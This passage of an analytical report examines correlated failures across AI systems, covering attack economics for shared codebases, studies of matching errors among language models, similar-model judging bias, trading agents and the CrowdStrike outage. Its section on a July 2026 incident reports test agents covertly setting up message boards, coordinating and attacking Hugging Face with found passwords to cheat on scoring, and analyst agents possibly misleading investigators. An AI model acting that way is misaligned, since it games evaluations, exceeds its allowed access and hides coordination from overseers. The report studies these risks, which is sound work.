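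The figure of 287 assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. Lohn (2026) writes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that most of today's mass attacks repeat the same technique, so against any given target they typically all fail or all succeed. AI could make attacks more varied, which would make the calculation more realistic.

There is some evidence that attackers prefer common targets. Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite a 2008 model by O'Donnell in which attackers ignore Macs until Macs make up at least a sixth of the market, assuming all operating systems are equally vulnerable. Surfshark's *92% of malware detections in 2026 were on Windows devices* (2026) reports that 66% of the company's antivirus users were on Windows, but Windows accounted for 92% of detections between January and July. Windows therefore had about six times as many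 detections per user as other systems. This difference fits the model, but Windows may also be easier to attack, or its users may take more risks.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and revived the debate. In *It Is Time to Act*, Geer (2024) argued that redundant components make a random fault less likely to bring down a whole system, but a deliberate one more likely to. Geer again argued that cascading failures are unavoidable if any technology becomes universal. Roslyn Layton weighed the benefits of concentrated security, opposed government intervention, and discussed staged releases and AI-driven testing as remedies.

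### When a codebase is worth attacking

The trust game helps show when a codebase is common enough to trust but still too rare to attack. In that game, a check is worth at most $20,000 per encounter. With amounts in thousands of dollars, free identity checks and one encounter per copy, a codebase is worth checking only if it has at least *C*/20 copies. If a successful attack earns the attacker *g* from every copy, it pays only when there are more than *A*/*g* copies. (This model and the figures based on it are extensions of the trust game and do not come from the literature.)

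The table assumes that an attack earns $100,000 per copy.

| Cost of a full check | Cost of an attack | Worth checking from | Worth attacking above | Trusted but not worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | $7 million | 35 copies | 70 copies | 35 to 70 copies |
| $70,000 | $700,000 | 4 copies | 7 copies | 4 to 7 copies |
| $70,000 | $7 million | 4 copies | 70 copies | 4 to 70 copies |
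| $700,000 | $700,000 | 35 copies | 7 copies | None |

The safe band disappears when *A*/*g* is less than *C*/20, so every codebase common enough to trust is also worth attacking. Here that happens when an attack costs less than five times as much as a full check, because each copy is worth $100,000 to the attacker while a check is worth only $20,000 to the client.

AI that can analyse code cheaply lowers both thresholds. If both costs fall by 90%, the band moves from 35–70 copies to 4–7. The band widens if only checks become cheaper, and disappears if only attacks do. It is unclear which cost will fall faster. Evaluators may have access to weights and records that attackers lack, but attackers need to find only one usable flaw.

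Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches the copies. The Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many users hadn't installed the update. A developer that runs all copies on its own servers could repair them at once, but clients would then need the new version checked.

If clients expect attacks on every codebase with more than 70 copies, they will avoid those codebases. In the original example, 1,000 encounters would then need at least 15 codebases, while the cost of checks would allow at most 28. Attackers would in effect be enforcing diversity. But a client that becomes the 71st user may consider only its own risk and ignore that it has made the other 70 users targets.

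A developer could instead make attacks more expensive as its codebase spreads. With 1,000 copies, an attack would have to cost at least $100 million to be unprofitable. The client and developer together earn $50,000 from each encounter, so even if they spent all of it on protection, every dollar would have to add at least two dollars to the attacker's costs.

Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, finds a similar burden on market leaders. In the model, a platform's market share is the square root of the ratio of its competitor's vulnerability to its own. If the competitor's vulnerability stays the same, a platform must cut its own by three quarters to double its share.

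Limiting how far an attack spreads may be more practical. If an attack reaches only 1% of copies, which is the upper estimate for the Storm worm, the threshold rises from 70 copies to 7,000. If the developer can always stop an attack before it reaches 70 copies, the attack loses money no matter how common the codebase is.

Attackers may also have costs for each victim. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that many technically possible attacks are unprofitable once the attacker has to choose targets and turn access into money. If these steps cost $50,000 per copy, the threshold doubles to 140 copies, and at $100,000 no number of copies makes the attack worthwhile.

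### Attackers that vary their methods and learn

Lohn examines what would happen if AI let attackers make huge numbers of independent attempts. Suppose a target has several layers of defence, and each attempt gets through any given layer with probability *p*. It gets through *k* layers with probability *p*^*k*, so the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is roughly *Np*^*k* when this is small. Ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attempts to about 0.1%. Against five million attempts, 27 such layers are enough. (The last figure is worked out from Lohn's formula.)

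In another version, attackers learn from their failures, and a layer stays broken once they have defeated it. Defenders can still win by detecting attackers before they break every layer. Lohn considers 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any gets through is below 5%.

Identical agents could weaken this protection. An attacker who can obtain a private copy may be able to practise on it undetected. Enough undetected attempts will eventually defeat every layer that the copy shares with the other agents. Layers outside the codebase, such as a bank's limit on transfers, still help if the attacker can't practise against them.

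Uniformity can also help defenders. Lohn assumes that defenders repair every broken layer when they catch an attacker, but leaves out the protection this gives against other attackers. If all owners of the same agent receive the repair, one detection can protect every copy. Lohn does not claim to settle whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

### Why larger fleets can face more risk

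In the two-threshold model, the attacker's only alternative is to do nothing. Nagaraj and Lee instead let the attacker choose between a model shared by *K* agents and a single agent elsewhere. The shared model is harder to break into, and attacking it brings a greater risk of punishment. But neither the difficulty nor the risk depends on *K*, while the damage grows with *K*, so the shared model becomes the better target once *K* is large enough.

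With their illustrative numbers, this happens at 36 agents for an attacker who wants profit, and at only five for one who wants to cause disruption and cares little about cost. Better protection and a greater risk of punishment raise the threshold but have almost no effect on attackers who are indifferent to both.

Nagaraj and Lee derived a minimum level of risk per agent for a common shock, assuming the shock had a fixed chance of occurring. When an attacker decides how much effort to invest, a larger fleet attracts more effort because it offers a bigger reward, so the minimum rises with the size of the fleet.

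In their example, the chance of an attack is *K*/2,000, and an attack does one unit of harm to every agent. They measure risk as the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes.

| Agents sharing a model | Risk if the chance of a shock is fixed at 3% | Risk if the attacker responds to fleet size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 or more | 0.75 | 1.15 |

(The figures for 60 and 100 agents follow from their formula.) The attacker in this example becomes a greater threat than the fixed shock once the fleet exceeds 60 agents. This result depends on the prize growing with the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same. It would not hold for a developer whose protection improves fast enough as the fleet grows, or who can stop an attack after a few copies. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how capable AI-assisted attackers are.

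Past attacks may be a poor guide to this risk. Most attackers want profit and may prefer easier targets, so the record would contain few attacks on shared models even if a disruptive attacker could cause a disaster. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, such a disaster has a 4% chance of happening, so the worst 4% of outcomes are all disasters, whatever the profit-seekers do.

A company can limit the damage without adding a second codebase by dividing its agents into isolated groups. In one simulation, an attack that spread from agent to agent reached 80% of an undivided fleet but only 5% of a fleet split into 16 groups. This works only if the attacker gets into just one group. An attacker who gets into all 16 can again reach 80%, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend separate credentials and supply chains for each group. Even then, groups that run the same codebase may share a vulnerability that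 lets the attacker into all of them.

Taking a dangerous ability away from the agents is more durable than monitoring, which has to improve as attackers do. No attacker can exploit an ability that an agent doesn't have. In the two-threshold model, removing abilities lowers *g*. If an attacker can take only $20,000 from each copy instead of $100,000, the codebase becomes worth attacking above 350 copies instead of 70.

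Nagaraj and Lee also propose that financial supervisors impose a charge that rises as more institutions rely on the same model. The trust game shows why such a charge might be justified. Suppose the chance of an attack is *K*/2,000, as in their example, and a successful attack costs each client $100,000. With 50 copies in use, a new client saves the others about $13,700 in total by sharing the $700,000 check, and adds $2,500 to their expected losses from attacks. With 200 copies, the saving is only about $3,500, while the added loss is $10,000. The two effects balance at about 118 copies. Beyond that point each new client leaves the others worse off, and without a charge it has no reason to take this into account. (These figures combine the two models and appear in neither.)

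## How correlated current AI systems are

Moving some agents to a second codebase protects clients only if the second doesn't fail in the same situations as the first. The calculations so far have assumed values for *r*, the correlation between failures. Researchers have measured how alike AI systems are at three levels: copies of one codebase, different agents on one base model, and models from different companies. Most of these measurements use answers to test questions, which are much easier to collect than records of agents failing at work.

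### Copies, and agents that share a model

Copies share every flaw in their code, but they don't always give the same output. In Ballestero and colleagues' open-ended tasks, two copies often gave different answers, though their answers matched far more often than two people's did.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the range of a model's output with the range of its available training data. The output was much narrower. For example, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. The narrowing sometimes helped, since models wrote efficient code more often than the people they had learned from. Changing the prompt or making the output more random did not remove the narrowing.

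Agents built on the same base model share its weights but can differ in their instructions, tools and memory. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. Rewording the prompt produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

Further training may leave most of a model's errors in place. When a text-only Llama model and a larger relative that can also read images both got a test question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two agents that differ only in their instructions are probably at least this correlated on factual questions, although their instructions may lead them into different situations.

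### Models from different companies

The figure for the Llama pair comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

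Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Models that picked among the wrong answers at random would match 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on Hugging Face, where most questions have more options. On average, pairs of models actually matched 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face.

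They then estimated how much of the agreement went with particular features of the two models.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for an average pair with no company or architecture in common | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Added if both come from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

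(The last row is the sum of three of their estimates. HELM includes many models whose architecture is secret.) On HELM, high accuracy predicted shared errors much better than a shared developer did. The most extreme pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who chose them for variety would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

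Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for chance in another way. They first work out how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, assuming that each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Their measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

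CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of questions with ten options, by chance both would be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.30. Goel and colleagues also use the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident answer.

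One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models on both test collections.

Correlated outcomes predate today's chatbots. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial prediction services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They found that three competing services all succeeded on the same case more often, and all failed more often, than independent services would.

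*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers about which parts of a text matter most.

Similar models can all reject the same person, but they don't always. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap. Gorecki and Hardt, by contrast, found that rejection by every model was rare in their tasks, although the models were clearly similar. They place current systems somewhere between a monoculture and the opposite extreme, in which equally accurate models disagree so much that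 outcomes vary excessively.

### When a question is hard for every model

The main objection to these results is that models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Kim, Goel and their colleagues correct for chance using either each model's overall accuracy or random guessing, and both methods treat all questions as equally difficult.

A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and any model fails them 1% of the time, while 10% are hard and any model fails them 60% of the time. Two models that otherwise have nothing in common will then both fail on 3.6% of questions. If their failures were independent across all questions, they would both fail on only 0.5%. The correlation between their failures is 0.49, yet within each group of questions it is zero. (The example is invented.)

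In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) compared models on 27,842 test questions. The median CAPA between models, a measure of how much their mistakes overlap beyond chance, was 0.498. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation was −0.018. In a separate test of ten systems on 1,500 new questions, a small positive link between models from different families remained after the adjustment.

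This working paper, which lists a bot as its second author, warrants caution. Only about 4% of the 77,815 possible pairs among its 395 models had enough questions in common to be included, and outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis from the published data.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) provide stronger evidence on the same point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They tested the conclusions of Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg co-wrote, on data from the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. They then measured whether two models succeeded and failed together more often than these estimates predicted.

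The adjustment removed most of the excess correlation on HELM and made it slightly negative for some pairs. Jo and colleagues estimated a difficulty for every answer option, so the adjustment also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. This addresses a weakness in the 33% baseline, which treats all wrong answers as equally attractive.

But the adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. Nobody knows how hard a question is apart from how models do on it, so questions that most models fail count as hard. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the adjustment will attribute the models' shared errors to difficulty.

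When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Correlations among them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any pattern of joint failures.

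Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the HELM models are independent or too similar for the method to detect their shared errors. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that reflected who had made them and how, rather than strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there. Zinner found almost no match between clusters of failures and developers' names, but a developer's name gives less information about a model than its full history does.

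Question difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions more easily than it explains why they choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in a test got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions, which implies an average of about 61%. Tempting wrong answers or errors in the answer key could still explain this agreement without any shared flaw in the models.

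An owner who wants to know how often a backup will fail along with the main agent needs the unadjusted correlation. In the invented example, both models fail on 3.6% of questions, whatever the cause. The adjusted correlation helps the owner decide whether to look for a less similar backup. If difficulty explains all the joint failures, another model of the same ability won't reduce them, but if some correlation remains after the adjustment, a model with a different history might.

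### Using one model to check another

Shared errors cause a further problem if evaluators use language models to run their checks, because the checker may miss mistakes it shares with the agent. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a version of the test with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

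Choosing a checker from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether the same claims were true. They looked for *false agreement*, where two models both accept a false claim and so neither raises an objection. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate of false agreement is

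*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families, but false agreement was slightly higher.

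The formula explains why. If both models accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing one model with another that accepts only 15% of false claims lowers it to 8.1%, with the correlation still at 0.36. (The false agreement rates were calculated for this report.) A second family is therefore a poor choice if its models are noticeably less accurate.

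Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent models. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 under the earlier formula for the equivalent number of independent copies.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these consistent errors are more dangerous.

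### Trading agents that read the same news

Shared errors can do more harm when agents affect each other's surroundings. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and colleagues studied this with simulated trading. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and recorded what each would buy or sell. A sensible trader buys when the price is below an asset's true value, so the researchers subtracted each model's usual response to that gap and measured how strongly the remaining parts of the models' decisions were correlated.

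Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging the decisions of any number of these models would remove at most about half of a single model's variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48 (calculated from the reported figures).

The result about providers is weak evidence, because at most four of the 21 pairs can consist of models from the same company. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated pairs would. Part of the correlation may reflect sound judgement, since the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and good traders might respond to those in similar ways.

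In the second part, Ross and colleagues ran markets in which agents running one language model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. For all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the random traders. Agreement between the agents improved prices here because they were right about the asset's value.

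The researchers then had each agent read eight false comments in every round, claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The more language models there were in the market, the further prices were from the true value. When the models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of the models' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to between 42% and 68% with false commentary.

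Each of these markets contained only one language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixture would have behaved. But the same commentary misled all three models, which suggests that adding a second model to a market would have given little protection. A shared source of information can make agents fail together even if their codebases share no flaw. Zinner reports a similar effect in a deliberately severe test, where instructions that conflicted with the task made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent.

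### The attack on Hugging Face

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish two ways a group of agents can fail together. In *monoculture collapse*, agents on similar models fail on the same inputs because they have the same weaknesses. In *conformity bias*, agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging for themselves. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that monoculture collapse can look like success, because an operator may take the agents' agreement as confirmation. Its evidence comes mainly from the results of Kim and colleagues.

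An incident in July 2026 involved both shared dispositions and communication. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can break into a program through a specified weakness. Roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names.

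METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% of the attacking agents ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

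Several details suggest that the agents shared a disposition. They set up two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Newcomers often understood messages that gave almost no context, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and people had reported improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the disposition wasn't confined to one codebase.

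The attack depended heavily on communication. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and posted them. The next day it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent confirmed the method and posted instructions. Participation among agents on the board then climbed from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents acted as coordinators. One sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods, although it wasn't a main organiser of the attack.

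The agents' shared disposition probably explains why so few refused, and their communication probably explains why they attacked the same target on the same day. An isolated agent would have had to find the passwords and the method by itself. METR judged that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Without the board, the agents would most likely have made many separate attempts to cheat, most of them unsuccessful. To test this, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without a way to communicate, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model.

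The 90% figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, so it does not show that 90% of all copies would have joined. Agents usually reached the board by looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task, and they were a small fraction of those that OpenAI had launched. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. The 95% figure also does not show that the research model was more willing to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that comparison depends on how many agents of each model had the opportunity.

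The investigation also ran into the problem of similar judges. METR had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. These analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read, and METR couldn't rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

The correlation between agents changed within hours during the incident, which is the incident's most awkward feature for insurers and owners. Testing isolated copies before July would not have revealed this.

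### What a backup codebase is worth

None of these studies supports treating different codebases as independent by default. The table shows what the measured correlations would mean for two codebases that each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw. (The probabilities are calculated here.)

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Chance that both are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumption of independence | 1 in 10,000 |
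| 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 1 in 370 |
| 0.36 | Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 1 in 270 |
| 0.48 | Ross and colleagues, trading decisions | 1 in 210 |

At these values, adding a second codebase makes total failure two to four times less likely, compared with a hundred times if the two failed independently. Even the correlation of 0.1 in the earlier budget calculation may have been optimistic.

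The correlations in the table are between wrong answers or trading decisions, and those between serious flaws may differ. Flaws in a company's own software or tools may be nearly independent of flaws elsewhere, while flaws that come from common training data may be more correlated than the table's figures. To measure this directly, researchers would need to check many codebases for the same kinds of serious flaw and count how often two codebases share one.

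If models keep becoming more accurate and more alike, joint failures could become rarer while backups become less useful. Suppose each of two agents fails on 10% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.26. Both fail on 3.3% of tasks, so the backup fails in a third of the cases where the main agent fails. If the failure rate halves and the correlation rises to 0.48, both fail on 2.5% of tasks, but the backup fails in half of the cases where the main agent fails.

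## Ways to keep checking cheap without a single codebase

If a second codebase often fails alongside the first, it matters which parts of a system differ. Evaluators can reuse a check of any part that stays the same. Varying a part protects against flaws in it but may require a new check. The main options differ in which parts they vary.

| Option | What evaluators check once | What can vary | Main cost | Joint failures that remain |
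|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce one property with a small shared component | The component | The agents behind it | Agents must work within its rule | Flaws in the component or the rule |
| Release updates in stages | Each version | Which version a copy runs | Slower repairs | Flaws that appear rarely or late |
| Randomise the copies by machine | The codebase and the randomising tool | Internal details such as memory layout | A little computing time | Errors of design or judgment |
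| Write independent versions | The specification and the voting software | The whole program | Writing and checking every version | Mistakes that several authors make |
| Combine several models in one agent | The combined agent | The models inside it | Running every model for each decision | Errors that most of the models share |
| Vary the settings of one codebase | The codebase, over a range of settings | Thresholds and timing | A wider check | Flaws that don't depend on the settings |
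| Limit or tax shared dependence | Each codebase | The codebase | More full checks | Flaws that different codebases share |

### Checking a property instead of a program

A client may only need to know that an agent will never do certain things. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to ordinary software. The recipient of a program publishes a safety rule, for instance that the program must never read memory outside its own area. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the rule, and a small checker on the recipient's computer verifies the proof before the program runs. Finding the proof can take the author a lot of work, but verifying it is quick and mechanical, so the recipient can accept a rare program with a valid proof as easily as a common one.

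DupocBot follows the same principle and cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate. If an opponent supplied the proof, DupocBot would not need to search for it.

Proofs of this kind are out of reach for most of what a language model does, but a small program around the model can enforce some rules whatever the model decides. In the trust game, a developer earns $150,000 by stealing and $25,000 by cooperating. Suppose every payment goes through a gate that prevents an agent from taking more than $20,000 per job. Stealing then earns less than cooperating, so the client can trust the agent without checking whether it is honest. If checking the gate costs $700,000 and a million encounters rely on it, the cost is 70 cents per encounter, whether the agents run one codebase or a thousand. Full checks of a thousand codebases at the same price would cost $700 per encounter. (This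 example extends the trust game and isn't in the literature.)

The gate works only for rules that simple software can enforce. It can cap a payment, but it can't detect a foolish investment, and a low cap also blocks legitimate jobs that need larger transfers.

The gate is also a new common point of failure. A flaw in it affects every codebase behind it, and an attacker who finds that flaw can use it against all of them. Some protection remains while the agents behave well, but if the shared component can stop a computer from working, its failure does harm even when everything around it is sound.

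### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Its users included airlines, banks and hospitals, whose computers did very different work. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

The sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor's code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack patterns went out without these stages so that CrowdStrike could respond quickly to new threats.

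CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that went unnoticed for almost five months. In February, the company released a sensor version that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Each detection pattern specifies what to look for in every input. Until July, all the patterns accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The 12 automated test cases also accepted anything there. The feature passed a stress test in March, and the four patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked normally.

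On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which looked for a particular value in the 21st position. A validation program had checked and approved both, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, the affected computers were stuck crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

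The company had released the patterns because the March test had gone well, the validator had approved them and earlier patterns had worked. Reusing a check is dangerous when the new inputs fall outside the range it covered. Microsoft's certification did not prevent the failure either, because it covered each new version of the sensor and the patterns in use at the time, but not patterns released later. An identity check would not have helped, since every crashing computer ran the genuine, certified sensor.

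### What a staged release would have limited

CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern to a small group of computers first, watches the results, and then widens the release step by step. If the first group in July had been, hypothetically, 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The update would still have been flawed, but it crashed computers so soon after arriving that CrowdStrike would probably have noticed before widening the release.

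Customers now also have more control over when they receive new patterns. In July, staying a version or two behind on the sensor's code protected customers only if their version predated the February release, because the patterns went to every version from that release onward.

Staged releases are less likely to catch rare flaws. Suppose a new version of an agent makes a serious error in one job out of 10,000, and the first group of copies handles 1,000 jobs before the developer widens the release. The chance of seeing an error in that group is under 10%. An agent that cheats only when a large sum is at stake could pass every stage.

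Delay also leaves computers in the later groups without protection against a new attack for longer, and an attacker who studies a repair may learn which flaw to exploit in copies that haven't received it. For clients, a staged release means two versions are in use at once. Each needs its own check, although the first group's experience can serve as part of the check on the new version.

### Identical copies with random differences

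Some researchers would keep the single codebase and vary the copies automatically. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argue that the usual view of monocultures as exceptionally vulnerable is too simple. Considering how attackers would react, they call one codebase with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". Schneider and Lala (2009) add that such diversity makes it hard for one piece of malware to damage every machine.

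A common version of this defence randomises memory addresses. Many attacks take over a program by making it jump to a particular address. If the computer puts the program's parts in new random places each time it starts, the attacker has to guess the address. If there were 65,536 equally likely positions, for example, one attempt against each of a million copies would succeed about 15 times. Most of the other copies would crash, so randomisation protects a program's secrets better than it keeps the program running.

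The full check still holds, because the program does the same thing on ordinary inputs wherever it is in memory. The only extra work for evaluators is checking the randomising tool. Identity checks are just as easy if the computer chooses the layout at start-up, because every copy then runs from the same file, with the same hash. If the tool builds a different file for each copy, somebody has to certify that each file came from the approved source.

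Random memory addresses don't stop an attacker who exploits a careless setting or poses as a trusted partner, and they don't correct errors of design or judgment. A program that charges the wrong interest rate will charge it wherever its code sits in memory. Windows was already randomising its kernel's memory layout when the CrowdStrike update crashed it in 2024. Similarly, a message that persuades a language model to send money to a stranger works through its meaning, so the layout of the surrounding software makes no difference.

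### Retraining a model on the same data

A developer could also vary the model's judgment by training it several times on the same data with different random choices. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often all the resulting models get the same case wrong.

Suppose a single training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that wrongly rejects a certain job applicant. If the error comes from the random choices made during training, three separate runs will all produce it only 0.1% of the time. If it comes from a lack of similar people in the data, all three models will probably make it, and the joint error stays near 10%. (The numbers are illustrative.)

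Cohen and colleagues prove that when the data are at fault, extra training runs can't be relied on to help, and the developer needs more data. In one example, a group of qualified people makes up a small share *p* of the population. A sample of 1/*p* people contains one member of the group on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 14 times as much. (These figures are calculated from their formula.)

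They also identify a class of training methods for which repetition works well. A *replicable* method usually produces the same model from different samples of data, as long as its random choices stay the same. Because the model depends little on the particular sample, its errors depend mainly on the random choices, so a new run with new choices gives the applicant a real second chance.

Retrained models differ in ways nobody planned, so clients can't rely on a full check of one to cover the others. Randomizing memory addresses doesn't change a program's behaviour, so the check stays valid, but any flaws in that behaviour remain.

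### Programs written independently

*N-version programming* is a much older way to vary behaviour. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was used mostly in safety-critical engineering, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made the extra versions much cheaper to write, which has revived interest in the method.

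Checking several versions of a program still takes work, even when writing them takes little. Some engineers hoped to reduce that work by running two versions on a huge number of test cases and investigating only the cases where the outputs differed. This works only if the two versions rarely produce the same wrong output.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. Each program had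 to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

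Their counts also show how much voting would have helped. The table gives failures per million cases, averaged over every possible pair or group of three. (The averages are calculated from their published figures.)

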